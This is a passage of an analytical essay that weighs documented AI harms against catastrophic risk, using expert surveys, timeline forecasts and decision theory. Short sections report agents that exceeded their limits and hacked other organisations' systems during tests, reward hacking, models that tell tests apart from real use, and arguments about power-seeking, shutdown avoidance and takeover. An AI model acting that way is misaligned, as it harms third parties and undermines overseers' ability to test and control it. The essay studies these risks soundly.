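With constant risk, the same cut is worth 0.1v. The reply can therefore restore a very large value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk extremely low. Thorstad compares this to a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, it makes sense to spend a lot on surviving it. If it lasts for a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

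Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall so far. Ord hopes that humanity will become wiser and more united, but Thorstad estimates that even turning all countries into a single actor would make reducing existential risk at most twenty times as important to the people in charge. Another argument is that richer societies will spend more on safety because they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the main risks come from new technology, which is likely to keep advancing, and that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can deflect asteroids from Earth could also send one towards it.

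He leaves out the argument that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single agent able to manage the other risks. If that is likely, preventing an AI catastrophe could be worth far more than the constant-risk model implies. But it would also matter very much who or what that agent was.

### Risk aversion

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) shows that caution can make someone care less about preventing extinction, because extinction is not the worst thing that could happen. Greaves and MacAskill think caution would make someone care more, since the measures they recommend are ways to avoid catastrophes.

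Pettigrew begins with a birdwatcher who can either see 49 new species for certain or take an even chance of seeing 100 or none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, so the gamble has the higher expected value, 50 against 49. It still seems reasonable for her to choose the 49. Pettigrew represents this choice with a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak, in which people can give bad outcomes more weight than their probability and good outcomes less.

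Pettigrew then considers four possible futures. Humanity may die out within a century (a 1 in 100 chance), have a billion years of great happiness (1 in 100,000), have a billion years of misery (1 in 10 million), or have something in between. He assumes the misery is as bad as the happiness is good. A donation that lowers the chance of extinction makes the other three futures more likely in proportion. The donation is excellent by expected value because the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one.

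To model moderate risk aversion, he raises the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome to the power of 1.5. The two extreme futures then have these weights:

- Happiness: (1/100,000)^1.5 ≈ 1 in 32 million.
- Misery: 1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1.5 ≈ 1 in 6.7 million.

The weight on misery is now almost five times the weight on happiness. Making a long future more likely counts as making things worse, and a charity that would bring humanity to a painless end ranks above doing nothing. Pettigrew expects many readers to conclude that something must be wrong with the longtermists' theory of value, but he doesn't take a side.

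The result holds for any starting chance of extinction, but it depends on some of his other assumptions. Tripling the value of the happy future is enough to restore the usual ranking at this level of risk aversion. The ranking can also change if some of the money goes to making future lives better. The argument therefore counts against work that only keeps humanity alive. A risk-averse person would have an especially strong reason to fund AI research that makes a future of permanent misery less likely.

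### If preventing a birth wrongs nobody

Many people's first objection is to the premise about value. On one common view, preventing a life from starting wrongs nobody, because nobody exists to miss out. Extinction would then be terrible because of the people it killed, and perhaps because it ended projects they cared about, but the 10^14 lives that never began would not count as a loss.

The case for protecting people alive now remains, as does part of the case for protecting future people. Greaves and MacAskill point out that an AI takeover need not leave the world empty. An AI system, or a dictator who controls one, might rule a very large population for as long as civilisation lasts, and some of that population might be conscious software. The case for making those lives better would not depend on the idea that it is good to create people.

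A stricter version of the view rejects even this. Almost any large policy change affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations different people will exist. Nobody in the better future would have been worse off in the other one, because they would never have been born. Greaves and MacAskill find this version implausible, since it leaves us unable to compare two futures with different people in them. But Mogensen, in *Staking Our Future*, uses the same puzzle against their premise about duty. He argues that even if one future is better, it may not follow that we ought to bring it about, because there may be nobody to whom we owe it.

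### Should longtermists look only at existential risk?

Someone could accept all six premises and still not put existential risk above everything else. Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning one without an existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a case in which the rule fails. In it, small terrorist groups can make weapons that would kill everyone, and a strong world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero. But it would be more authoritarian and make the whole future 5% less valuable.

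- Without the world government: 99% × 100 = 99.
- With the world government: 100% × 95 = 95.

Maxipok favours the world government, though its expected value is lower.

The rule would work if almost every possible future were either close to worthless or close to the best we could achieve. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues this is unlikely. Groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, so that some parts of the future go well and others badly. A permanent dictator might also learn what is good but not care about achieving it.

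Supporters of Maxipok can also argue that only a catastrophe will have lasting effects. The paper replies that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely by copying itself and checking the copies against the original. It considers a permanent settlement of this kind at least as likely as extinction this century. On this view, longtermists should also work on issues such as the legal rights of digital minds and whether powerful countries remain democratic.

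This brings longtermism closer to some present concerns, but not all. Limiting what a government may do with automated systems could rank highly if the limits were still in force when advanced AI arrived. Repaying the Dutch families whom the tax office falsely accused would rank highly only if it helped to establish such limits. The relief to the families would still count, but beside 10^14 future lives it would have almost no effect on the decision.

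## Should thinly evidenced risks count for less than documented harms?

The estimates of AI risk in the calculations so far, from Ord's 10% down to the 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill took as a minimum, all rest on judgement, while the Dutch tax office is known to have ruined families. This difference in evidence may not justify giving documented harms more weight, because poor evidence about a catastrophe does not make it unlikely, and the records of present harm are incomplete too.

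### Gaps in the record of present harm

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) reports that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm, holds more than 1,000 entries. That total doesn't measure the amount of harm, because one entry may concern a single car crash and another a system that made decisions about thousands of people. The database also depends on somebody noticing a harm and reporting it, so it is more likely to include a fake video of a president than the rejection of a job applicant who never learned that a program had turned her down. A rise in the yearly number of entries could mean that AI is doing more damage or that journalists are looking harder.

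An audit can find harms that no victim reported. Researchers compared patients' scores with their medical records and discovered the bias in the American health-care algorithm described earlier. But this kind of audit measures how a system treats different groups, and finding out whose health suffered takes further work. Auditors also need data that the system's owner may refuse to share.

Courts can order an AI system's owner to produce documents and then decide whether the system caused a particular person's loss. A judgment is strong evidence about that case, but it doesn't reliably show how common such cases are, since many victims cannot afford to sue and many companies settle before trial.

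The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds a similar gap for scams, blackmail and fabricated sexual images. There is plenty of evidence that criminals use AI for all three, but little systematic data on how often they do or how badly their victims suffer. Unreported cases probably make the total harm larger than the recorded harm, though some of the losses would have happened without AI.

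### Evidence about something that has not happened

The evidence about catastrophe consists of arguments, experiments on AI systems and expert opinion. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of dry tomato plants it could see, and the agent put a bucket over its head. This shows that a system can satisfy its instructions in a way nobody intended, but the agent was very simple. Bengio and colleagues report a different problem with more advanced models, which now more often distinguish a test from real use. This makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring.

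Experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe range from about zero to 99%, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). The paper's survey found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned. Knowing the research might make them worry more, but people who already worry are also more likely to read it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a larger 2023 survey in which 38% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction if AI comes to outperform humans at every task.

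### The Delphi study of 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks separately. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The risks included present harms, such as discrimination, fraud and loss of privacy, and more speculative dangers, such as AI systems pursuing goals that conflict with human ones. For each risk within their expertise, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause by September 2030.

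"Catastrophic" meant more than one million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy. If governments and companies did nothing new about AI risks, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of becoming catastrophic within five years. If they took practical and cost-effective measures, the average estimates were still above 10% for five risks and above 5% for all 24.

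| Risk | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 17% | 7% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 17% | 9% |

The other two risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

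Saeri and colleagues set a low threshold for a catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley's definition required 5,000 times as many deaths, and the financial threshold of $100 billion is about 0.3% of a year's American output. Saeri and colleagues first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. Experts could therefore have been thinking of events as different as a very bad year for online fraud and a war.

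The percentages also can't be combined into an overall forecast. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining them as if the risks were independent, because catastrophic outcomes are probably correlated. If 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The categories overlap as well, so an AI-designed biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

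Saeri and colleagues describe their figures as "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". The participants knew their subjects but had no record of accurate forecasting. Some had volunteered, and people may take the risks they specialise in more seriously than others do. For some risks, the average came from as few as 34 people. Saeri and colleagues found their results broadly consistent with those from forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so the experts' estimates could still be several times too high.

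The experts also judged AI users and members of the public affected by AI decisions to be highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly all the risks, but at most moderately responsible for addressing them. They gave most of the responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated the companies that supply computing power and data as the least vulnerable. Saeri and colleagues see an incentive problem, since a developer that slows down to make its systems safer bears the burden while the public gets most of the benefit.

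The study is less useful for deciding what to fund, because Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would work or what they would cost.

### Experts and superforecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on particular dangers. Others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over periods of up to about two years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for all causes by 2100, and *The Economics of p(doom)* gives those for AI:

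| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | about 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimate for AI was about eight times the superforecasters', and few participants changed their minds even though the Institute paid them for persuading others. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasts for 2030 from this tournament and a similar exercise ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%, far below the figures in their own study. They attribute the gap to the tournament's definition of a catastrophe, which required 800 million deaths rather than the one million in their study.

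Some of the shorter-range questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given only a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters gave the actual results an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. An earlier experiment described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) also found that both groups underestimated AI progress.

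This is a reason to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve, but rapid progress need not end in disaster. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the experts were further off on the cost of green hydrogen. The Institute found no correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their view of extinction risk.

The question's format may also affect the answer. In a survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when people answered in odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when they answered in percentages. A member of the Institute's staff guessed that the effect would be weaker among tournament participants. Recruitment may matter too, since about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

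### The sceptics' case

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on such probabilities. Astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from past impacts and the laws of motion. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no series of similar events to count and no accepted theory to calculate from, so they can rely only on personal judgement. A good record on ordinary questions doesn't help much, because events this rare give us almost no chance to catch a forecaster's mistakes. The argument is strong, but it also counts against anyone who is confident that the risk is close to zero.

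Thorstad challenges a common argument behind the numbers, which holds that power is useful for almost any goal, so advanced AI systems will seek it and eventually disempower humanity. He replies that money is useful to him too, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. The argument works only if AI systems want power so much, and care about people so little, that they would accept the ruin of humanity to get it. A system with slightly wrong goals, such as one that values people drinking green tea a little too much, would not accept that.

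He thinks today's language models are evidence against such extreme indifference. He told GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it said no and gave moral reasons.

Thorstad also considers a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, which shows that under most of the possible preferences an agent could have, staying switched on is better than shutting down because it keeps more options open. Thorstad objects that most possible preferences may be very unlikely. There are many more ways to harm an old lady than to help her across the street, but this does not make a decent person likely to harm her. An AI system's preferences depend on how people train it, which the theorem does not take into account. He concludes that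 the present level of international concern needs a much stronger argument, and that doubts about the risk make other causes relatively more attractive.

Even if Thorstad is right about power-seeking, AI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish AI systems that pursue their own goals from accidents and deliberate misuse. Misuse could lead to disaster even if the AI had no goals of its own. Swoboda and colleagues cite a system designed to find medicines, which researchers showed could generate thousands of potential chemical weapons instead.

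Swoboda and colleagues also ask for evidence from critics who claim that talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI. They find no evidence of this and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

### What the 2026 incidents add

In 2026 AI companies disclosed several cases in which their agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, acted outside the limits people had set for them. Some agents broke into other organisations' computer systems during security tests. These cases are present harms, but they are also evidence about catastrophic risk. They weaken Thorstad's argument from GPT-4o's answer, because a system that can explain why an action is wrong may still take that action during a task. They also make it harder to assume that developers can contain their agents.

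The incidents do not show that the agents were seeking lasting power, could have kept it, or would have accepted mass deaths to get it. We also can't turn a handful of incidents into a rate without knowing how many similar tasks ended safely.

Suppose such incidents are three times as likely in a world heading for an AI catastrophe as in one that is not. By Bayes' rule, someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 1% should raise it to about 3%, and someone who had put it at 10% should raise it to 25%. Both should worry more, but they would still disagree. A sceptic who thinks the incidents are equally likely in both worlds should not change their estimate.

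Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why They Disagree*, which used language models to compare the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction disagreed mainly about forecasts and causes, such as whether people could recover from a failure of control, and rarely about present facts. Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the result suggests that documenting more incidents will not settle the dispute unless those incidents are also evidence about the disputed causes.

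### A low probability and an uncertain one

If a bag holds 1,000 balls and exactly one is black, you know that the chance of drawing the black ball is only 0.1%. If a second bag of 1,000 balls holds somewhere between 1 and 100 black ones, the chance could be anything from 0.1% to 10%. Decision theorists call this second kind of uncertainty ambiguity. The risk of AI catastrophe is more like the second bag, except that people also disagree about the range.

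Suppose $1 billion of research would remove one ten-thousandth of the risk of a catastrophe that kills all 340 million Americans. The alternative is again the medical software programme, which would prevent 200 deaths for the same money. The research then saves, in expectation:

- At a risk of 0.1%: 34 lives.
- At 1%: 340 lives.
- At 5.05%: 1,717 lives.
- At 10%: 3,400 lives.

The research does more good if the risk is above about 0.6%. The tournament's median forecasts of extinction from AI fall on either side of this figure. At the superforecasters' 0.38%, the research would save 129 lives, and at the experts' 3% it would save 1,020.

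One way to handle the range is to average it. The ordinary average of 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, and the geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1%. The research comes out ahead on either average, though its value is about five times higher with the ordinary one. Someone who mostly believes the sceptics, and gives 90% of the weight to 0.1% and 10% to the higher figure, still gets a fairly high ordinary average of 1.09%.

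A worst-case rule uses the least favourable probability in the range, so it values the research at 3,400 lives. The rule is weak because it lets whoever proposes the highest credible probability control the decision. If someone persuades us to extend the range to 50%, the research appears five times as valuable, even if we think that figure is very unlikely to be right.

A precautionary rule can set a limit on the risk instead. For example, it might forbid anyone to build a system without showing that its risk of causing mass death is below 1%. If estimates of that risk ranged from 0.1% to 10%, a developer could not show this. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Such a rule requires someone to lower the risk, but it does not determine whether research is the best way to do so or how much to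 spend.

### Should a speculative risk count as zero?

Some people would rather count a risk as zero until there is evidence that it has harmed someone. Zero is a more confident estimate than the superforecasters' 0.38%, not a neutral starting point, and anyone who believed it would refuse to spend even a dollar on prevention. A sceptic doesn't need to assume zero, since any estimate below 0.6% favours the medical programme in this example.

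The rule would also leave some present harms undiscovered. Researchers who treated unproven harms as nonexistent would have had no reason to audit the health-care algorithm.

A better argument for a discount is that, of the many disasters people can imagine, those with the highest risk estimates tend to attract the most attention. Some of those estimates will be high because somebody made a mistake. When the evidence for an estimate is weak, we should therefore move only part of the way towards it from what we would otherwise have believed. This lowers the probability we assign to the disaster, but it gives no further reason to count each expected death for less.

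How far the estimate falls depends on the starting assumption. It may fall close to zero for someone who starts from the fact that humanity has survived every earlier technology, but probably not for someone who starts from the thought that people have never had to control anything more intelligent than themselves.

### Does deep uncertainty favour caution?

Others conclude the opposite, that we should be more careful the less we know. This argument is most convincing when a mistake would be permanent. As Grey and Segerie point out, humanity could not learn from an existential catastrophe. If a delay would do little harm and better evidence is expected, it makes sense to wait before releasing a system that nobody may be able to control.

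Waiting can also do harm, for instance if the system would have helped to cure a disease. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

Uncertainty can even favour funding work on the present harm. The worst-case rule made the research look best when we applied it only to the probability of catastrophe, but we are also uncertain whether the research will work. If we assume the worst about that too, the research saves nobody and the medical programme still saves 200 people. A cautious trustee has to decide whether to guard against the catastrophe or against wasting the money.

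Thorstad is right to ask for a strong argument before governments take drastic action, but weaker arguments can justify milder measures. A rule requiring AI companies to report serious incidents would impose a fairly small burden, be easy to repeal, and improve the evidence about both present harms and catastrophic risk. A long halt to AI development would impose a far greater burden, and the people who missed out on AI's benefits could reasonably ask for better evidence than a survey of expert opinion.

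## Do short AI timelines remove the difference between present and future harm?

Waiting for better evidence makes sense only if there is time to wait. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a given level of ability. Some forecasters now think AI could outperform the best human experts within about a year. If AI caused a catastrophe that soon, it would kill people who are alive today, perhaps including the families whom the Dutch tax office falsely accused. Several authors conclude that we can want to prevent such a catastrophe even if we don't care about future generations.

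### The argument and its critics

The blogger Scott Alexander made the case before the recent rush of short forecasts. The argument of Alexander (2022), in *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, has four steps:

- AI powerful enough to transform the world may arrive within decades. Alexander cited the researcher Ajeya Cotra's estimates of a 10% chance by 2031 and 50% by 2052.
- If its goals conflict with ours, it might kill everyone.
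- The victims would include most people now alive. In his words, "if you're under ~50, unaligned AI might kill you and everyone you know".
- So anyone who cares about people alive today has a strong reason to prevent it, whatever they think about people in the year 30,000.

Slow Boring's *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, a newsletter article, likewise holds that curbing existential risk seems important "even without big philosophy ideas".

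Even a strong reason to prevent something may not make it the top priority. In a forum exchange called *From an altruistic cause prioritization perspective, existential risk seems to require longtermism*, one participant makes the claim in the title and another replies by citing Alexander's post. But Alexander describes a case where longtermism changes the choice. You can either save a billion people from poverty for certain or take a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all ten billion people. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, the options are equally good for people alive now, but a longtermist would choose to try to prevent the war.

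He doubts that such cases arise in practice. By his figures, cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 7,000 present lives in expectation. The best charities could save that many for $30 million, and he thinks $30 million should buy a much larger cut in the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures imply that it would buy a cut of less than one in a million, saving only about 2,400 present lives in expectation. But on their other assumptions, research does more for living people than bed nets once the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is above about 0.3%, three times their figure.

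Only the risk within those people's lifetimes counts towards the 0.3%, since few of them would still be alive for a catastrophe in 2100. The argument therefore depends on both when AI arrives and how dangerous it is.

### How soon do forecasters expect it?

The prominent forecasts with the shortest timelines come from the AI Futures Project, which updates them regularly. In August 2026, one of its members, Brendan Halstead, gave a 60% chance of an "automated coder" by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. An automated coder is an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.

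By November the group expected faster progress. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. A company with such a system would choose it alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

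Their main new evidence was *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Under even the most aggressive of the AI Futures Project's earlier models, the chance of an AI-driven speed-up this large by November was less than 4%.

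Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepts that the redactions make checking harder but says the details could help other developers go faster. He also notes METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training models on its own.

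Much then depends on whether faster AI research produces AI that speeds up research further. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds that if it does, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks such extrapolations wrongly treat test results as a measure of real work. On METR's benchmark, the tasks AI could complete with 80% reliability grew from ones that take a person a few seconds in early 2020 to ones that take four hours in early 2026. Internal company data put the equivalent task length at about nine minutes at Google and, after Naam's adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He thinks benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a machine can grade.

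Even a hundredfold gap is only about seven doublings, so AI would close it in a little over two years if task length doubled every four months. Naam's stronger evidence is that the figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. A few months of data from one company are not conclusive, but they are a good reason not to treat the 2027 date as established.

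The slowest of the main forecasts comes from the expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The panel's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists, with a median date of 2050 if that happens.

| Source | What would arrive | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 |
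| OpenAI's target, as The Indian Express reports it | AI that can advance AI research | March 2028 |
| AI Futures Project (Halstead), August 2026 | Automated coder | 60% by 2030, 80% by 2035 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026 | Agreement that general AI exists | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

These dates are for different milestones, so the forecasters disagree less than they appear to. The AI Futures Project's dates also all assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

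Recent experience favours forecasters who expected faster AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters were the most mistaken. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected in six months typically took six to 18 months. But 80,000 Hours reviewed five groups of forecasters in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and considered none of them especially reliable.

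Alexander's argument doesn't depend on the fast forecasts. If there is an 80% chance by 2100 and half of that falls before 2050, the chance by 2050 is about 40%, close to the estimate he used in 2022. People who are 20 to 45 today will be 44 to 69 in 2050, so even under the slow forecast, most of today's younger people could be among the victims.

### Which of the five contrasts disappear?

Short timelines largely remove the difference between present and future harm. At the US government's discount rates of 3% and 7%, a life saved in 2028 is worth 94% and 87% as much as one saved in 2026, while a life saved in 2050 is worth 49% and 20% as much. Discounting can therefore hardly affect the comparison if the catastrophe is two years away, but it still could if the catastrophe comes in 2050. A catastrophe in 2050 would also take fewer years of life from people alive today than one in 2028.

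Eight billion deaths would be an enormous loss even without counting anyone who might be born later. But for someone who counts only living people, a disaster that killed nine-tenths of humanity would be nine-tenths as bad as extinction. This person therefore has less reason than a longtermist to favour work on extinction over work on other disasters.

A forecast that advanced AI will arrive soon is not evidence that it will be dangerous. Thorstad contrasts immediate harms from AI with distant ones, which he calls speculative. If the fast forecasts are right, the latter harms are not distant. But his doubt about whether AI systems would seek power to a degree that would ruin humanity applies as much to a system built in 2027 as to one built in 2050.

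**Identified and statistical victims.** An early date doesn't help anyone to pick out the victims of a catastrophe that kills only some of us.

Extinction would be as permanent in 2027 as in 2050, but a shorter timeline leaves people less time to prevent it. They may have even less time than the forecasts suggest. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz distinguishes the date when AI reaches some ability from the "Point of No Return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. People might pass that point before anyone had died.

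### Multiplying the two chances

Ord's method of multiplying the chance that AI arrives by the chance that it then causes a catastrophe also works for shorter periods, such as the one up to January 2035. The fast forecast here is Halstead's 80%, although that figure is for an automated coder, which might not be capable enough to cause a catastrophe. The slow forecast is 10%, an invented figure that would fit a median of 2050. The chance of catastrophe once AI arrives is either Ord's 20% or a sceptic's 2%.

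| | Catastrophe if AI arrives: 20% | Catastrophe if AI arrives: 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Fast forecast (80%) | 16% | 1.6% |
| Slow forecast (10%) | 2% | 0.2% |

Someone who expects AI late but thinks it dangerous should worry slightly more about this period than someone who expects it soon but thinks it fairly safe. Suppose $1 billion of research again removes one ten-thousandth of the risk. The expected number of American lives saved is then 5,440 for someone who expects dangerous AI soon, 680 for dangerous AI late, 544 for fairly safe AI soon, and 68 for fairly safe AI late. Only the last figure is below the 200 deaths that the medical software programme would prevent.

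The two chances may not be independent. Lifland and colleagues argue that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher reliably share human aims, and they would have less time to learn how if one arrived early. In that case, someone who moves from the slow forecast to the fast one should also raise their estimate of the danger.

### Does urgency favour research?

If the danger is close, there may be only one chance to act. Lifland and colleagues call for companies to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI, and then for an international agreement. They fear that a company would otherwise use a superhuman AI researcher with the wrong aims to build the AI's successors, and that China could probably steal the method for training it.

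But a short timeline also leaves less time for research to pay off. Suppose that research funded today produces nothing usable until January 2030. On Halstead's forecast, there is a 60% chance that AI arrives before then. The research can affect only the 20% of cases in which AI arrives between 2030 and 2035. On the slow forecast, suppose that 2 of the 10 percentage points fall before 2030, which leaves 8. With Ord's 20% for the danger:

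- **Fast forecast:** 20% × 20% = 4% of risk still open to influence, and 1,360 lives saved per $1 billion.
- **Slow forecast:** 8% × 20% = 1.6%, and 544 lives.

The research previously looked eight times as valuable on the fast forecast as on the slow one, but now it looks only two and a half times as valuable. If we extend the period to 2050, the difference almost disappears, because at most 40 percentage points remain on the fast forecast and about 38 on the slow one.

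Short timelines mainly strengthen the case for measures that work immediately, such as better security or a pause. A pause would also give slower research time to finish. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) notes that most earlier work tried to predict AI's arrival date as if it were fixed, and asks instead which date would carry the least total risk. A forecast that AI will arrive before the research is done can therefore be a reason to delay AI.

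Present harms have deadlines too. A family about to lose its home may need a lawyer this month, and winning the case three years later won't undo the eviction.

### What would a wrong forecast cost?

If the earlier rate of 100,000 families per $1 billion holds, the foundation's $5 million could spare 500 families a false accusation. On the first calculation, with Ord's 20%, spending the same money on research would save about 27 American lives in expectation if the fast forecast is right and about three if the slow one is.

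If the trustees wrongly believe the fast forecast, they leave 500 families without help to save three expected lives. If they wrongly believe the slow one, they help the families but give up 27 expected lives. At $10 million per life, research is the better choice if sparing a family is worth less than $68,000 on the slow forecast, or less than $544,000 on the fast one. The forecast therefore changes the choice for a trustee who values sparing a family at $100,000, but not for one who values it at $20,000 or $1 million.

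A short forecast can also be wrong more than once. According to Mowshowitz, Lifland moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027 after METR's report, and later evidence could lead him to move it back. If the trustees postponed help whenever a catastrophe seemed a year away, they might postpone it indefinitely. Mowshowitz thinks a superhuman researcher in 2027 is slightly less likely than not, and wants plans that would work whether the crucial events happen that year or later.

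MacAskill, replying to Alexander, worried that the cause could lose support. If AI progress slowed, people who had joined because they feared for their own lives might leave, and those who had warned them would lose credibility. Others might decide that AI's benefits to the present generation outweighed the danger, and try to speed up its development.

If the trustees wrongly reject the short forecast, their $5 million almost certainly would not have prevented the catastrophe anyway. Their mistake therefore loses the 27 expected lives that the grant might have saved, not the 340 million that a catastrophe would take. Extinction would be permanent and would kill the 500 families too, but that is not enough reason to err on the side of the short forecast.

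## How do people weigh vivid harms against abstract ones, and does one worry crowd out the other?

The foundation's trustees have to decide how much it is worth to spare a family a false accusation, and how likely a catastrophe is. Psychologists have found that people's answers to such questions can change with how a harm is described, even when the facts stay the same. Some of these effects make present harms seem more important, and others make catastrophe seem more important.

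### Known and unknown victims

In 1987 a small girl known as "Baby Jessica" fell into a well in Texas, and strangers sent more than $700,000 for her rescue. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, point out that the same money might have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care. People tend to do more for a known person than for an unknown one, which psychologists call the identifiable victim effect.

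A name or a photograph also tells donors something about the victim, so Small and Loewenstein designed an experiment without either. They gave students $10 each, took it back from half of them by lot, and let the others share their money with one of the losers. Some drew the loser's number before deciding how much to give, and others drew it afterwards. Nobody learned whose number it was. Those who drew before deciding gave $3.42 on average, and the rest gave $2.12.

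They found a smaller difference outside the laboratory. People in Pittsburgh who had just earned $5 for a survey received a letter from Habitat for Humanity, a housing charity, describing four families. They gave an average of $2.93 when the letter said the charity had already chosen which family to help, and $2.33 when it said the charity would choose later.

We know which families the Dutch tax office wrongly accused, but not whom the next faulty system will accuse. This difference could draw money towards compensating the known families and away from testing the next system, even though both address the same kind of harm.

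Showing people a victim's face seemed to make more difference. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) asked people to give part of $5 to Save the Children. Those who saw a picture of one little girl and read about her gave $2.83, while those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.17.

Later work found much weaker effects. Lee and Feeley's *The identifiable victim effect* (2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05, so identification explained about 0.25% of the variation in how much people helped. The effect was reliable mainly for single victims and for appeals with features such as a photograph of a poor child. Maier and colleagues repeated the Save the Children experiments in 2024 and estimated an effect of zero, with an upper limit of 0.3% of the variation, according to *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in FORRT's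 catalogue of replications. But their participants made hypothetical donations, while the original participants gave real money.

Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024) repeated a different experiment with 2,003 Americans in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*. FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect* lists this replication as failed too, because people were no more willing to contribute to a single identified victim than to a single unidentified one.

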